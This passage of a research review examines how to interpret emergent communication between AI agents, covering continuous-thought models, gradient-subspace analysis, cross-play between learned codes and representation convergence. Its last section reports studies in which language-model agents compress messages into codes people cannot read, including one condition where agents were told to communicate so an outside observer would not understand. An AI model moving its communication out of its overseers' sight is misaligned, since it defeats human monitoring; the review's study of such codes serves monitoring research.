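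The paper reports no control for this plot. The most useful control would be the same plot for the original language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, with its last hidden state fed back six times in the same way. If the same clusters appear, HyLaT's training did not create them. HyLaT first trains a single agent to produce vectors and text, then trains agents to interact. A plot made between these two stages would separate the effect of learning to communicate from the effect of learning to produce vectors. The paper already tests the accuracy of a version without the second stage, so this comparison should be easy to make.

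The analyst could then subtract each dataset's average from its vectors. A message about a particular question has to differ from other messages in the same dataset, so its content should be in the remaining variation. Knowing how much the vectors matter would also help. HyLaT's accuracy stayed stable when the researchers added moderate random noise to every vector, and they attribute this to the text channel, which carries the final answers.

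### Messages a model sends to itself

HyLaT's vectors are *continuous thoughts*, hidden states that a model feeds back as input in place of a word. We can think of them as messages from one step of computation to a later one. Researchers have studied them with much better controls than they have used for most messages between agents.

Two systems dominate this research. Coconut starts with examples of written reasoning and replaces all the written steps with continuous thoughts in stages. CODI trains a model to solve problems both with written reasoning and with continuous thoughts, and to make the hidden state at a key position similar in the two cases. Neither method specifies what each thought should mean, so the meanings develop during training, as they do in an emergent code.

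Earlier studies reported that these thoughts had recognisable structure. On questions about chains of categories, Coconut seemed to perform a breadth-first search, which explores several paths at once before choosing one. On arithmetic problems, CODI seemed to store intermediate results in its thoughts.

Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, tested whether these patterns depend on the mechanisms that were supposed to explain them. They trained versions of GPT-2 small, with six continuous thoughts where the method uses them, and compared Coconut and CODI with four controls:

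| Control | How it works |
|---|---|
| Pause tokens | Follows Coconut's training stages, but uses learned tokens instead of fed-back hidden states |
| Mixed-stage Coconut | Feeds back hidden states, but training draws on other stages with a probability of 30% |
| Written reasoning | Learns to write out its steps and never trains with continuous thoughts |
| Base model | GPT-2 without training on the task |

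For the last two, the researchers inserted thought positions that the models had never trained with.

### The same patterns without the mechanism

Aswal and colleagues looked for signs of search by interrupting the model after each thought, making it continue with the word "Every", and recording the probability of each category at the corresponding depth of the graph. As earlier work had reported, Coconut assigned more probability to the correct categories with each further thought and spread its probability less widely.

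The pause-token model showed the same pattern without feeding back any hidden states. The mixed-stage model did feed them back but showed the reverse pattern, with probabilities that were high at shallow depths and decreased further along the graph. Feeding back hidden states is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for the search-like pattern. The probability was also concentrated on categories that led to the right answer, whereas a model exploring several paths at once should also keep some wrong candidates open. Some of the models could still be searching, because the pause-token model can carry out several steps of computation across its layers.

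The researchers looked for a scratchpad by applying the logit lens to each thought and checking whether the resulting words matched intermediate results in the correct solution. The pause-token model produced more matches overall than CODI. CODI's readings tended to alternate between intermediate results and formatting symbols, but so did those of Coconut, the mixed-stage model and the written-reasoning model. The base model produced almost no matches, so the lens did not create them by itself, but training on worked solutions may be enough to produce them.

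Aswal and colleagues repeated the experiments with Llama-3.2-1B. CODI's alternation disappeared, but arithmetic accuracy still fell from 44.6% to 23.5% without the model's thoughts. The alternation can therefore appear without the proposed mechanism, and its absence doesn't show that the thoughts are unimportant.

The mixed-stage model also shows that a clear plot can be misleading. On the category questions, 99.1% of the variance in its GPT-2 thoughts reflected only how many thoughts it had already produced, and a two-dimensional plot separated the steps almost perfectly. But removing this variation hardly affected accuracy.

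### When the thoughts matter

Aswal and colleagues then removed all the thoughts when testing the GPT-2 models. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | Categories | Without thoughts | Arithmetic | Without thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0 | 97.8 | 35.7 | 7.7 |
| CODI | 80.0 | 80.0 | 41.8 | 25.6 |
| Pause tokens | 95.4 | 95.6 | 26.4 | 21.4 |
| Mixed-stage Coconut | 96.0 | 91.8 | 30.8 | 39.1 |

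Coconut's performance on the category questions did not depend on its thoughts, even though researchers had interpreted those thoughts as a search on that same task. Its arithmetic score fell by 28 points without them.

Part of that loss probably comes from putting the model in an unfamiliar situation. In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) trained GPT-2 small to answer similar arithmetic problems immediately, and it got 16.8% right. Coconut's 7.7% is lower, so it must have lost more than the benefit of extra thinking. The mixed-stage model improved without its thoughts, possibly because its training included more examples with written reasoning and it went back to writing out the steps.

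A test that keeps the thoughts in place gives better evidence. Aswal and colleagues ran a model on one problem, inserted hidden states saved from a second, and measured how much of the second problem's output this restored. On the category questions, inserting the thoughts restored almost nothing, while inserting the states from the question restored most of the output. For Coconut and CODI on arithmetic, inserting all the thoughts together restored the most, even though the model's input was still the first problem. The arithmetic thoughts must therefore contain information about the particular problem. In the Llama models, this held clearly for CODI but not for Coconut.

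### Keeping only the directions that affect the output

These results are a problem for any geometric analysis that starts with the whole hidden state. Aswal and colleagues propose first finding the directions to which the model's answer is sensitive, and then studying the geometry within them. Their method has five steps:

1. Run the model on many examples and measure its loss, which is high when it gives the correct answer a low probability.
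2. For each example, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to one thought. The gradient is a vector that points in the direction in which a small change to the thought would raise the loss fastest.
3. Stack the gradients as the rows of a matrix and use a singular value decomposition to find the directions they share. Keep the fewest directions that account for 95% of the gradients' total squared size. These directions span the *gradient subspace*.
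4. Split each thought into the part inside this subspace and the part outside it.
5. Remove or amplify the part inside, and compare the effect with that of changing a random subspace of the same size.

If *B* is a matrix whose columns are the chosen directions, the edited thought is

*h*′ = *h* + (α − 1) *BB*ᵀ*h*.

Setting α to 0 removes the part of the thought inside the subspace, setting it to 1 leaves the thought unchanged, and larger values amplify that part. Suppose a thought is (10, 1) and the gradients from two examples are (0, 2) and (0, −1). The thought's first entry is much larger than its second, but small changes to it would not affect the loss. The gradient subspace is the second axis, so setting α to 0 gives (10, 0) and setting it to 5 gives (10, 5).

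On arithmetic, removing the gradient subspace lowered accuracy in every model, while removing a random subspace had almost no effect. This is good evidence that the method finds directions the models use. On the category questions, removing the subspace had no effect, but amplifying it strongly could still change the answers.

The results of amplification are harder to interpret. Gradients were also computed for the answer each model predicted. In the Llama version of Coconut, multiplying the part of the hidden state picked out by these gradients by 10 changed 93% of answers to category questions, while doing the same in random subspaces changed none. The same treatment never changed CODI's answers, even with a factor of 100. On arithmetic, it changed 17% of Coconut's answers, compared with 36% for random subspaces. Such large edits produce states that the model would never generate, so they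 are better evidence of what could influence its answers than of what normally does.

### The geometry inside the subspace

The next table describes the gradient subspaces in the GPT-2 models, whose states have 768 dimensions. The overlap column compares the subspaces of neighbouring thoughts. The overlap is 1 if the subspaces are the same and would be below 0.2 for random subspaces of these sizes.

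| Model and task | Directions | Share of the thought's length | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut, categories | 12 | 3% | 0.97 |
| Coconut, arithmetic | 127 | 37% | 0.51 |
| CODI, categories | 33 | 10% | 0.90 |
| CODI, arithmetic | 36 | 31% | 0.27 |

For Coconut on the category questions, only a tiny part of each thought could affect the answer, and an ordinary plot could easily miss it. On arithmetic, that part is larger, and its directions change more from one thought to the next. CODI's arithmetic subspaces alternate between about 15 and about 57 directions. This fits its logit-lens readings, which alternate between results and formatting symbols, but unlike those readings, the subspaces are made up of directions the output is sensitive to.

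Aswal and colleagues also tested how well they could predict each thought from earlier ones, using a score that is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for always guessing the average. On the category questions, copying Coconut's previous thought scored 0.99, so the thoughts looked almost static. Inside the gradient subspace, copying scored 0.78 and a small neural network scored 0.98. The researchers conclude that the part of the thought that matters keeps changing in a predictable way.

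Some of that change may come from the method, because each thought has its own gradient subspace. If a thought stayed at (3, 4) while the subspace switched from the first axis to the second, the part of the thought inside the subspace would still change from (3, 0) to (0, 4). The effect could be large for the pause-token model, where copying scored 0.999 on whole thoughts but −0.47 inside the subspaces. Using one subspace for all steps would avoid this problem.

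The link between changing subspaces and influential thoughts did not hold in the Llama models. Coconut's subspaces were more stable on arithmetic than on the category questions, yet removing the thoughts lowered arithmetic accuracy from 33.2% to 12.1% and made no difference on the category questions. An analyst therefore cannot infer from the geometry alone that thoughts affect accuracy.

An analyst can apply the method to messages between agents by computing the gradient of the receiver's loss with respect to the message. Similarity structures calculated or probes trained inside the resulting subspace are less likely to pick up differences that the receiver ignores. The analyst still has to interpret the subspace's directions and test that interpretation with swaps.

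It also does not separate structure the code created from structure that was already there. In the delivery example, the receiver might well use the ordinary circle of months. To find out what communication added, the analyst can project the control model's states onto the same subspace and look for differences, such as gaps between the quarters.

### Why studies of continuous thoughts disagree

*Do Latent Tokens Think?* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) concluded that Coconut's thoughts are mostly placeholders. The researchers trained four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and swapped thoughts between multiple-choice questions on general knowledge. With LLaMA 3 8B, this changed 18% of the answers but left accuracy at about 61%. Swapping written reasoning changed 53% of the answers and lowered accuracy from 63% to 43%.

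Their plots also showed the thoughts lying far from the embeddings of ordinary words, and they took this as a further sign that the thoughts were hard to interpret. But the distance was there even in a model without any Coconut training, so the training did not create it. The distance is also weak evidence about what the thoughts contain, since a model's final hidden states serve a different function from its input embeddings and can hold plenty of information without resembling them.

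*Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* reached nearly the opposite conclusion in June 2026, using models of up to 8 billion parameters. It reports that the thoughts had a geometry similar to that of the hidden states at the end of written reasoning steps, and that a linear map could predict those states from the thoughts. The logit lens's top word matched the corresponding written step 38% of the time.

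The match between the hidden states of the thoughts and those of the written steps shows that the thoughts contain information related to the written reasoning. But both sets of states come from the same questions, so they could be similar even if the thoughts added nothing. A useful control would be the hidden state at the end of the question, before the first thought. If it predicts the written steps as well as the thoughts do, the thoughts are not responsible for the match.

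The study's interventions suggest that the thoughts had a limited effect. Removing all of them changed only 10.7% of answers. Edits designed to favour the right answer changed up to 24%, which shows that the thoughts can steer the model but not that they normally do. Replacing a problem's thoughts with another problem's changed 2.5% of answers, compared with 95% for written reasoning. Adjusting the thoughts along directions identified in the analysis improved accuracy on maths benchmarks by 0.4 to 1.8 points.

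The choice of task probably explains much of the disagreement. Dilgren and Wiegreffe stopped Coconut and CODI after different numbers of thoughts. On two sets of logic questions, the models almost always gave the same answer with no thoughts, while on arithmetic they needed at least some. For the exchange test, Zhang and colleagues trained their models on one of those sets of logic questions, which did little to teach the models to use their thoughts, and then tested them on general knowledge, which required something different.

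Dilgren and Wiegreffe found much clearer content on arithmetic. In one problem, the task is to work out how long someone spends on three 10-minute crosswords and eight 5-minute sudokus. The top words for Coconut's thoughts included 30, 40 and 70, the two subtotals and the answer. Across models, the researchers recovered a complete correct solution for 65–93% of the problems that the models answered correctly.

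They also modified the questions and checked whether the decoded values changed as the proposed solution predicted. The values did so for most correct answers but only a minority of wrong ones. This is stronger evidence than a match with a known solution, because it shows that the values depend on the problem in the expected way. It does not show that feeding back hidden states produces them, since Aswal and colleagues found similar matches in the pause-token model.

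Better performance does not show that a model's continuous thoughts are useful. Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained models that could answer immediately, write out their reasoning or use continuous thoughts. Coconut's apparent advantage on the logic questions disappeared in a comparison with the same model's immediate answers, so the benefit probably came from its training. On arithmetic, the GPT-2 version of Coconut also did no better with thoughts than with immediate answers, while CODI did 5.9 points better with thoughts.

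The amount of training may matter too. The original Coconut experiments on logic questions trained GPT-2 for 50 passes through the data, whereas Zhang and colleagues trained much larger models for six. A larger model may solve the same problem within its ordinary layers and have less need for extra steps. No study has varied size, task and length of training separately, so it is unclear how much each contributes.

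The training objective can also shape the geometry. *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems* (2026) found that CODI's thoughts moved between two regions and converged, while Coconut's spread out over successive steps. It links the clear separation of Coconut's thoughts to training that gradually replaces written steps with latent ones. HyLaT uses an objective like CODI's, which pulls the hidden state just before the answer towards the hidden state at the same point after a written explanation. HyLaT's messages could therefore resemble written text because of this objective, even if the agents never needed to understand each other. The right control would be to train with the same objective but without the exchange of messages.

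## Whether a reading carries over to other training runs and models

A decoder built for one pair of agents' messages can fail on another pair that learned the same task, even when both pairs communicate perfectly, because the reward depends on whether the sender and receiver agree with each other, whichever symbols they use.

### Equally good codes

Suppose a sender has to tell a receiver which of four directions to take, and two pairs of agents learn these codes:

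| Direction | First pair | Second pair |
|---|---|---|
| north | A | C |
| east | B | A |
| south | C | D |
| west | D | B |

Both codes work every time, but a decoder fitted on the first pair would misread every message from the second. There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways to assign four symbols to four directions, and all 24 earn the same reward if the receiver interprets the symbols as the sender uses them. If the second pair's code is picked at random from the 24, the decoder decodes one direction in four correctly on average, which is no better than guessing. It gets all four directions right for one of the 24 codes and all four wrong for nine of them.

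A sender can rotate its hidden-state vectors in any way that the receiver reverses, so the same message can be encoded in infinitely many equivalent ways. A direction that represents "north" in one sender-receiver pair may therefore represent nothing in another.

Relabelling changes the symbols but not how the code groups situations. The finding that agents use a separate symbol for each direction would hold for both pairs above, and a few messages with known meanings would be enough to repair the decoder. If the codes group situations differently, relabelling doesn't help. Suppose one pair uses its two symbols for the colour of the four objects in the earlier example, and another pair uses them for shape. A colour decoder from the first pair would be correct for about half of the second pair's messages, however the analyst matches the symbols.

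Cross-play tests whether two codes are compatible by pairing a sender from one training run with a receiver from another. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) notes that agents trained together often develop arbitrary conventions that fail with other partners. In *Learning Multi-Agent Communication with Contrastive Learning* (2023), one training method performed better than the others across random seeds, but its cross-play results were far from optimal.

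Agents can avoid arbitrary conventions if something distinguishes the symbols. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) trains each agent with partners that use randomly relabelled states and actions, so conventions that depend on arbitrary names don't improve their score. Four interchangeable symbols would be useless under this training. *Quasi-Equivalence Discovery for Zero-Shot Emergent Communication* (2021) builds on the method by adding a penalty for sending messages and making some meanings more common than others. Suppose the four directions come up 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the time, and the symbols carry penalties of 1, 2, 3 and 4 points. If the most common direction gets the symbol with the smallest penalty, the next most common gets the next smallest, and so on, the average penalty is 2 points. The other 23 codes all have higher average penalties, so agents that have never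 met can arrive at the same code.

Agents can also develop a shared code by interacting. *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (2026) describes a method that leads a population of agents to converge on one set of symbols. A decoder should then work across that population, though a second population could settle on different symbols.

### Twenty-five codes for one task

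Chauhan and Bera measured how much separately learned codes differ in their task with the aerial observer and the ground vehicle. The goal lies in one of four sectors, and the vehicle can sense it only within 0.7 metres. Each of the observer's four symbols carries at most 2 bits. The researchers trained 25 pairs of agents from different random seeds, which reached the goal about 98% of the time.

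Using the symbols to predict the goal's sector was 17.6 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the most common value. The gain was 16.7 points for the required steering direction, about 2 for distance and about 1 for elapsed time. There was no significant gain for whether the vehicle was already facing the right way.

They then tested all 600 pairings of a sender from one run with a receiver from another. They also tried relabelling the sender's symbols to suit the receiver, using either one relabelling throughout or a separate one for each of four contexts. The success rates for the relabelled codes in the table are derived from the share of the gap that each recovered.

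| Pairing | Share of gap recovered | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Trained together | – | 98.0% |
| Cross-play | 0% | 14.4% |
| Cross-play, one relabelling | 17.3% | about 29% |
| Cross-play, relabelling by context | 14.7% | about 27% |
| Cross-play, shuffled control | 8.6% | about 22% |

The shuffled control recovered 8.6% of the gap, although shuffling should have destroyed any real correspondence between the codes. Chauhan and Bera attribute part of this recovery to relabelling that moves messages towards symbols the receiver encounters more often. The control's confidence interval overlaps those of both real relabellings, so little of their gain is clear evidence that the codes correspond. Even at the upper end of its interval, the best relabelling recovers only 23% of the gap.

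Cross-play also did worse than a scripted vehicle that used no messages. That vehicle drove to the centre of one sector and succeeded 24.2% of the time. If every code had only named the sectors, with the names assigned at random, cross-play should have scored about the same. Its lower score suggests that the codes differ in more than their labels.

Decoders carried over no better than receivers. A decoder fitted on one run identified the sector from the symbol 53.5% of the time in that run, compared with 44.5% for always guessing the most common sector. On other runs, it was right 27.1% of the time before relabelling and 41.6% after. An analyst who had studied only one run could have reported a reading that was correct for that run but wrong for the other 24.

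### When optimal codes must agree

Chauhan and Bera also prove a theorem about when the best possible codes are all relabellings of one another. The relabelling may depend on what both agents already know. For example, the symbols A and B might swap meanings after the first message without causing confusion.

The proof works because reward depends only on how a code groups situations, not on which symbols it uses. With finitely many situations and symbols, there are finitely many groupings. If no two groupings earn the same reward, a single grouping is best. Every optimal code must use that grouping, so optimal codes can differ only in which symbol they assign to each group.

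This requires a task of limited length and agents that share knowledge of the environment and of how the protocol works. The limit on message size must be tight enough to reduce the agents' reward, and the tasks must be varied enough that merging any two groups would reduce it too. No two groupings can be tied.

Symmetrical tasks can easily have several equally good codes. Suppose the sender has only three symbols for four equally common directions. It must use one symbol for two of them, and the receiver will choose correctly 75% of the time. The sender could merge any of six pairs equally well, and relabelling the symbols can't turn one of these groupings into another. In an exact calculation on a small task, Chauhan and Bera found that the optimal codes were all relabellings of one another with two or four symbols, but not with three, so a larger vocabulary can make a code less predictable.

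If the theorem applied to the trained agents, relabelling by context should have worked at least as well as a single relabelling. It did worse, but two of the contexts contained almost no data, so Chauhan and Bera conclude that the experiment could not test the theorem.

The task may not have met the theorem's conditions. A hand-designed sender that used the same 2 bits to identify the sector succeeded 99.9% of the time, compared with 100% for an unlimited channel, so the limit barely reduced success. The observer could also send up to 160 symbols in an episode, far more than it needed to identify one of four sectors, so many different codes could work equally well. The theorem also doesn't cover suboptimal codes, and learned codes may be suboptimal.

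### Codes built on a shared vision network

Agents may still develop different codes when they start from the same representation of their inputs. Levy, Paradise and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*, trained agents to pick a photograph out of ten using six-symbol messages. The sender and receiver shared an image network already trained to classify photographs. The researchers then trained a translation system on the messages and a separate collection of English captions, without matching captions to messages.

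The translations often named the main object but added false details. Their BLEU scores, which measure overlap with human captions on a scale from 0 to 100, averaged 6.1 to 9.2 across four versions of the game. Messages from untrained agents scored 0.07, but this baseline is probably too easy to beat, since even a fluent caption for the wrong photograph would share some phrases with the right one. The improvement over untrained agents was smaller on a measure of how well the text fits the picture, where the translations scored 0.18 to 0.19, compared with 0.15 for untrained agents and 0.29 for human captions.

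How well the system translated a given photograph was almost uncorrelated across random seeds. Levy and colleagues conclude that each run had produced its own protocol. The evidence is indirect, because separately trained translation systems could make different mistakes even on equivalent codes. Pairing agents from different runs (cross-play) would have tested the conclusion directly. Still, nothing in the result suggests that agents develop the same code when they use the same image network.

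### What separate language models have in common

Language models show much more agreement when researchers compare their hidden states for the same text. *Semantic Convergence* (Son, Rathore and colleagues, 2025) compared two Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. It used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a hidden state into a small number of active features, and paired the features that responded most similarly to text. In the middle layers, a measure of matching directions that tolerates unequal stretching reached 0.73, compared with at most 0.034 for random pairs. The RSA score reached only 0.22. The models therefore seem to share many features but arrange them differently. However, they are not fully independent, because they belong to the same family and both learned partly by imitating a larger model.

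Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, studied 23 models from six families. They recorded each of about 1,000 words in a neutral sentence and in sentences that drew attention to something specific, such as the feelings it evokes. The difference between the two hidden states is the word's shift. To predict the shift of a new word *w* in a second model, they computed

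predicted shift = Σ *s*ⱼ *d*ⱼ / Σ |*s*ⱼ|,

where *d*ⱼ is the shift of a known word in the second model and *s*ⱼ is the cosine similarity between the shifts of *w* and that word in the first model. If "grief" moves much like "sorrow" in the first model, the prediction for "grief" in the second relies heavily on how "sorrow" moves there.

These predictions were consistently better than those made with shuffled similarities or random vectors, for three target models and at three depths. Scrambling the contexts reduced the agreement between models, as did replacing one model with word vectors based on co-occurrence. So the models share more than simple word statistics. But the method requires knowing which word in one model corresponds to which in the other, and an analyst comparing two emergent codes doesn't have that information.

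### Translation without paired examples

Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, translated without a dictionary between models that turn a whole passage of text into a single vector. Their method, vec2vec, learns from a million passages for each model, with no passage in both sets. Small networks map each model's vectors into a common space and back out. Training rewards translations that look like real vectors from the other model, that return to the original when translated back, and that preserve the similarities between passages.

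For models built on different underlying networks, the correct vector was the nearest of 8,192 candidates to the translated one in 82–100% of cases, compared with about 0% without translation. The average cosine similarity with the correct vector reached 0.92 for one pair of models, but those models shared a type of underlying network, and their vectors already matched perfectly without translation. Cosine similarity is also an unreliable measure here, since a rival method scored 0.85 on another pair but almost never identified the right passage.

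The method has limits that matter for emergent codes:

- On medical records, which were unlike the training passages, accuracy fell to 1% for some pairs of models.
- Translation into the space of CLIP, a model trained on both images and text, was at most 35% accurate.
- Only 3 of 15 training runs between unrelated models succeeded within a fixed budget, compared with 14 of 15 between related ones. Jha and colleagues used the best of several runs, but an analyst with an unknown code might not be able to tell which run was best.
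- With 10,000 vectors from one of the models instead of a million, accuracy was 1%. With 50,000, it was 81%. Many emergent codes do not have that many distinct messages.

Jha and colleagues present their results as supporting a strong form of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that increasingly capable networks converge on a shared model of reality. Others dispute how much converges. Gröger and colleagues found lasting convergence only among near neighbours. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) finds that agreement on which items are related also extends to the large-scale structure, but that agreement on exact distances is much weaker. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that correcting for the choice of the best layers can itself remove the global trend, so the question remains open. Someone reusing a decoder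 can more safely assume that neighbours will carry over than that distances will.

### Reconciling the two results

The studies of language models compare hidden states for the same text, whereas Chauhan and Bera compared the symbols that agents chose to send. Their 25 observers might also represent the four sectors similarly internally and differ only in the messages they attach to them, but Chauhan and Bera did not compare the observers' hidden states.

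Shared data probably explains much of the agreement between language models. *Reality and Practice* (ICML 2026) points out that the representation networks are supposed to converge on is itself a statistic of which things occur together in the data. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, networks trained separately on different views of one world learn the same representation up to a rotation. Even then, a decoder fitted to one network won't work on another until someone finds the rotation between them.

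Text makes the rotation easier to find because it is uneven. Some subjects are more common than others, and some clusters of passages are denser, so there may be only one good way to fit one model's vectors onto another's. Four equally common symbols lack this unevenness, so all 24 ways of matching them to another agent's symbols look alike. Penalties for sending messages and unequal frequencies help independently trained agents find a common code for the same reason.

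Pretraining also gives language-model agents words that already have meanings. Two separate pairs of agents might both shorten "north" to "N", whereas agents trained from scratch have no reason to prefer one symbol over another. Levy and colleagues' agents shared a representation of pictures, but their symbols had no prior meaning. If this explanation is right, codes made of abbreviations should carry over between language models much better than codes made of arbitrary letters.

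### An experiment with language-model agents

In *From Signals to Structure* (2026), language models play a version of Lewis's signalling game. They describe objects using short strings of arbitrary letters and record which conventions worked. Researchers could build on this game to test whether pretraining supplies a common frame. They could have 25 pairs from each of two language-model families, and 25 pairs of small networks trained from scratch, develop codes for the same objects. Some language-model pairs would use arbitrary letters, while others could invent abbreviations.

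Researchers would have to vary the order of the letters and objects in the instructions from pair to pair. Otherwise, every pair might assign A to the first object on the list, and the codes would match for a trivial reason. In cross-play, each receiver should keep its own notes but get no feedback, because feedback could let a language model learn its new partner's code during the test. Researchers would fit relabellings on some objects, test them on others, and include a shuffled control.

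Researchers could also test whether a geometric reading carries over from one model family to another. They would train a probe for colour on the receivers' hidden states in the first family, then fit a rotation between the two families' hidden states using only plain-English descriptions of the objects, with no coded messages. If the probe can then read colour from coded messages in the second family, the two codes use geometry that the models already shared.

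If the codes use arbitrary letters, cross-play should stay near chance before relabelling even if the probe transfers, because separately trained receivers could translate different letters into the same familiar concepts. If the codes use abbreviations, cross-play should succeed more often even before relabelling. If the probe works across model families on plain English but not on coded messages, and still works on coded messages within each family, the shared frame does not extend to the code.

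## Applying the analysis to codes that language-model agents write as text

Agents built on language models usually start by writing plain English, but some teams of agents shorten it until people can no longer read their messages. The result may still be English with different spellings, or it may divide situations into categories that English has no words for. The difference matters to anyone monitoring the agents, because a glossary that translates the code into English words would be enough to read re-spelled English but would misrepresent a code with its own categories.

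### GlossoGen

*GlossoGen* (Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues, 2026) introduced a platform for studying how such codes develop. In its main scenario, a Veyru, a cube-shaped alien that emits sounds and colours, has fallen dangerously ill on Earth. One agent is with the patient but knows nothing about Veyru medicine. The other is a doctor who knows the medicine but depends on the first agent to report symptoms. According to Schmidt Sciences' *AI Agents Evolve Their Own Languages* (2026), the patient gets worse if the two take too long to communicate, so short messages help. Agents also developed their own language in another GlossoGen task, a game called Spot the Differences.

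The news report *AI agents can develop languages humans can't understand* (2026) gives the example of an instruction that shrank over several rounds from a full English sentence to "@D8fB", which the other agent understood and acted on. Nobody had told the agents to encode their messages, and they had no reason to hide them.

Codes formed only when the agents were under pressure to be brief, ran on a strong underlying model, and had a "postmortem" between rounds in which they could agree on conventions. New agents learned a code just by seeing it used, even if they ran on weaker models that could not have invented it.

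Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found that the codes were compositional and morphologically productive, so agents could build new words from existing parts. They also found that the codes were too far from English for people to understand. These findings do not establish whether the codes are new languages or re-encoded English. A cipher of English would also be compositional and productive, because English is, and people could not read it without the key. "@D8fB" might stand for five English words, one per character, or it might name a procedure that the agents worked out together for a set of patients that no short English phrase describes.

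### Jargon in agent societies

The codes in open-ended simulations look more like jargon. Fernández de Lis (2026), in *AI agents invent their own language to shut humans out*, describes an experiment in which the company Emergence ran eight simulated worlds of ten agents each for up to 16 days. Seven worlds each used a different model, and the eighth used a mixture. The share of messages the researchers could not understand approached 55% in the Gemini world and 50% in the GPT world, but stayed below 5% for almost the whole experiment in the Qwen and Mistral worlds.

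The researchers did work out what some of the expressions meant. In the GPT world, "clean null" came to mean that someone had checked for a signal and found none. In the mixed world, a "cold read" was an independent check used to settle a dispute. Both have simple English definitions, so they look like new names for familiar ideas.

The messages that nobody could explain are harder to classify and may not have had a definite meaning. Baronchelli (2026), in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*, notes that some relied on shared metaphors and others used technical jargon that did not clearly refer to anything. He adds that the experiment ran each world only once and, despite the headlines, did not show agents inventing an entirely new language or deliberately hiding their conversations.

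Ordinary words can also take on a special function. Baronchelli describes how agents in an OpenAI evaluation coordinated through a shared message board, where words such as "HOLD", "VETO" and "owner" came to affect how the agents acted.

### What controlled studies have measured

Smaller experiments give the agents a fixed set of objects, which makes the code measurable. In *From Signals to Structure*, two copies of GPT-5.4 mini played a signalling game with eight objects that were red or blue, circular or square, and small or large. The sender described one object with three symbols from an alphabet of three, and the receiver had to pick it from four candidates. Both agents always saw the last 20 rounds. *From Signals to Structure* compared five designs that differed in what else the agents could keep. The table gives averages over three runs for the last 50 of 200 rounds.

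| Additional memory | Correct | Topographic similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Shared table of messages that had worked | 83% | 0.00 |
| None | 66% | 0.35 |
| Private notebook | 65% | 0.00 |
| Private list of codes | 53% | 0.18 |
| Private list and a note on general rules | 46% | 0.12 |

The agents with the shared table did best, but they did not give similar objects similar messages. They could look up each message, so they did not need a systematic code. The agents without additional memory had the highest topographic similarity, but this may be partly luck because the standard deviation across the three runs was 0.23.

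The same agents used ambiguous messages. For 75% of objects, the sender's most common message was also its most common message for another object. The agents could still score fairly well because the receiver had only four candidates. A receiver that guessed among the candidates matching the message would be right 49% of the time if messages conveyed only colour, and 79% of the time if every object shared its message with exactly one other. A score of 66% therefore does not imply that the code distinguishes all eight objects.

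Agents with a private notebook performed better when they had more messages available than they needed. The most reliable configuration had 25 possible messages for the eight objects and was 87% accurate. In some runs with more messages, the sender used separate positions for colour and shape.

This design leaves little room for new categories. The instructions name the objects in English, as in "red_circle_small", and tell the sender to reuse the same code for the same object. In a sample explanation from the study, an agent states that "A B A" maps to that name. The paper describes the language as a mapping from arbitrary signals onto meanings that already have a structure.

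*Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization* tested two different models with fixed weights. In each round, the sender described an object in a message, and the receiver tried to pick that object from eight. The objects were the 4,096 possible four-letter strings from an eight-letter alphabet, and the messages were twelve-symbol strings from a two-symbol alphabet. After each round, the agents learned only whether the receiver had picked correctly. A separate optimiser for each agent then used that agent's results to rewrite its prompt. In successful runs, the sender gave each letter its own block of three symbols, so "zjvx" became "ggm mgm gmm mmm". The code also worked for objects that had never come up in play.

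A harder version had 216 objects of three letters each and messages of eight symbols. Three blocks of three symbols no longer fit, but the whole message can encode the object as one number. If the six letters have values from 0 to 5, the object with values 2, 0, 3 becomes 2 × 36 + 0 × 6 + 3 = 75, or 01001011 in binary. Changing the last value to 4 gives 76, or 01001100, which changes three symbols. Changing it from 4 to 5 gives 77, or 01001101, which changes one. Although the rule is completely systematic, equal changes to the object cause unequal changes to the message, which lowers topographic similarity.

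The basic system performed near chance on this version. Some runs succeeded after the researchers penalised the sender for reusing messages, kept successful rounds in the receiver's memory, and optimised the sender first. The successful codes appear in plain text in the optimised prompts, so researchers don't need to infer them from hidden states.

*From Signals to Structure* describes an earlier experiment by Kouwenhoven and colleagues that also used copies of one language model. Their artificial languages began with a separate signal for each whole object and gained compositional structure as they passed from one generation of agents to the next. However, the agents could make messages longer, and many objects ended up with the same signal.

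Agents that describe pictures have more freedom to choose what to mention. Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models*, had a sender describe one of ten images so that a receiver could identify it. When they told GPT-4o agents to invent a concise language for flags, the receiver identified the correct flag 89% of the time from descriptions of about ten characters, compared with 79% for ordinary English of that length. A receiver that did not know about the invented language did about 10 to 15 percentage points worse on flags, which means that much of the language could still be read as English. That receiver did 30 to 40 points worse on computer-generated scenes of simple shapes.

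Carmeli and colleagues counted a word as new if it was missing from standard English word lists. Both "Surfdog" and "Varok" count as new, although most English speakers could guess what "Surfdog" describes. The rate of new words therefore measures how often agents use unlisted words, but gives little evidence of whether those words express new concepts.

In another condition, the agents had to communicate in a way that an outside observer would not understand. Even when the sender and receiver each invented a language separately, two GPT-4o agents identified the right flag 71% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. On average, they were about 30 percentage points more accurate than the best pairs of different models. The two copies had the same instructions, images and training, so they may have tended to invent similar words without developing a convention between them.

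### The missing hidden-state studies

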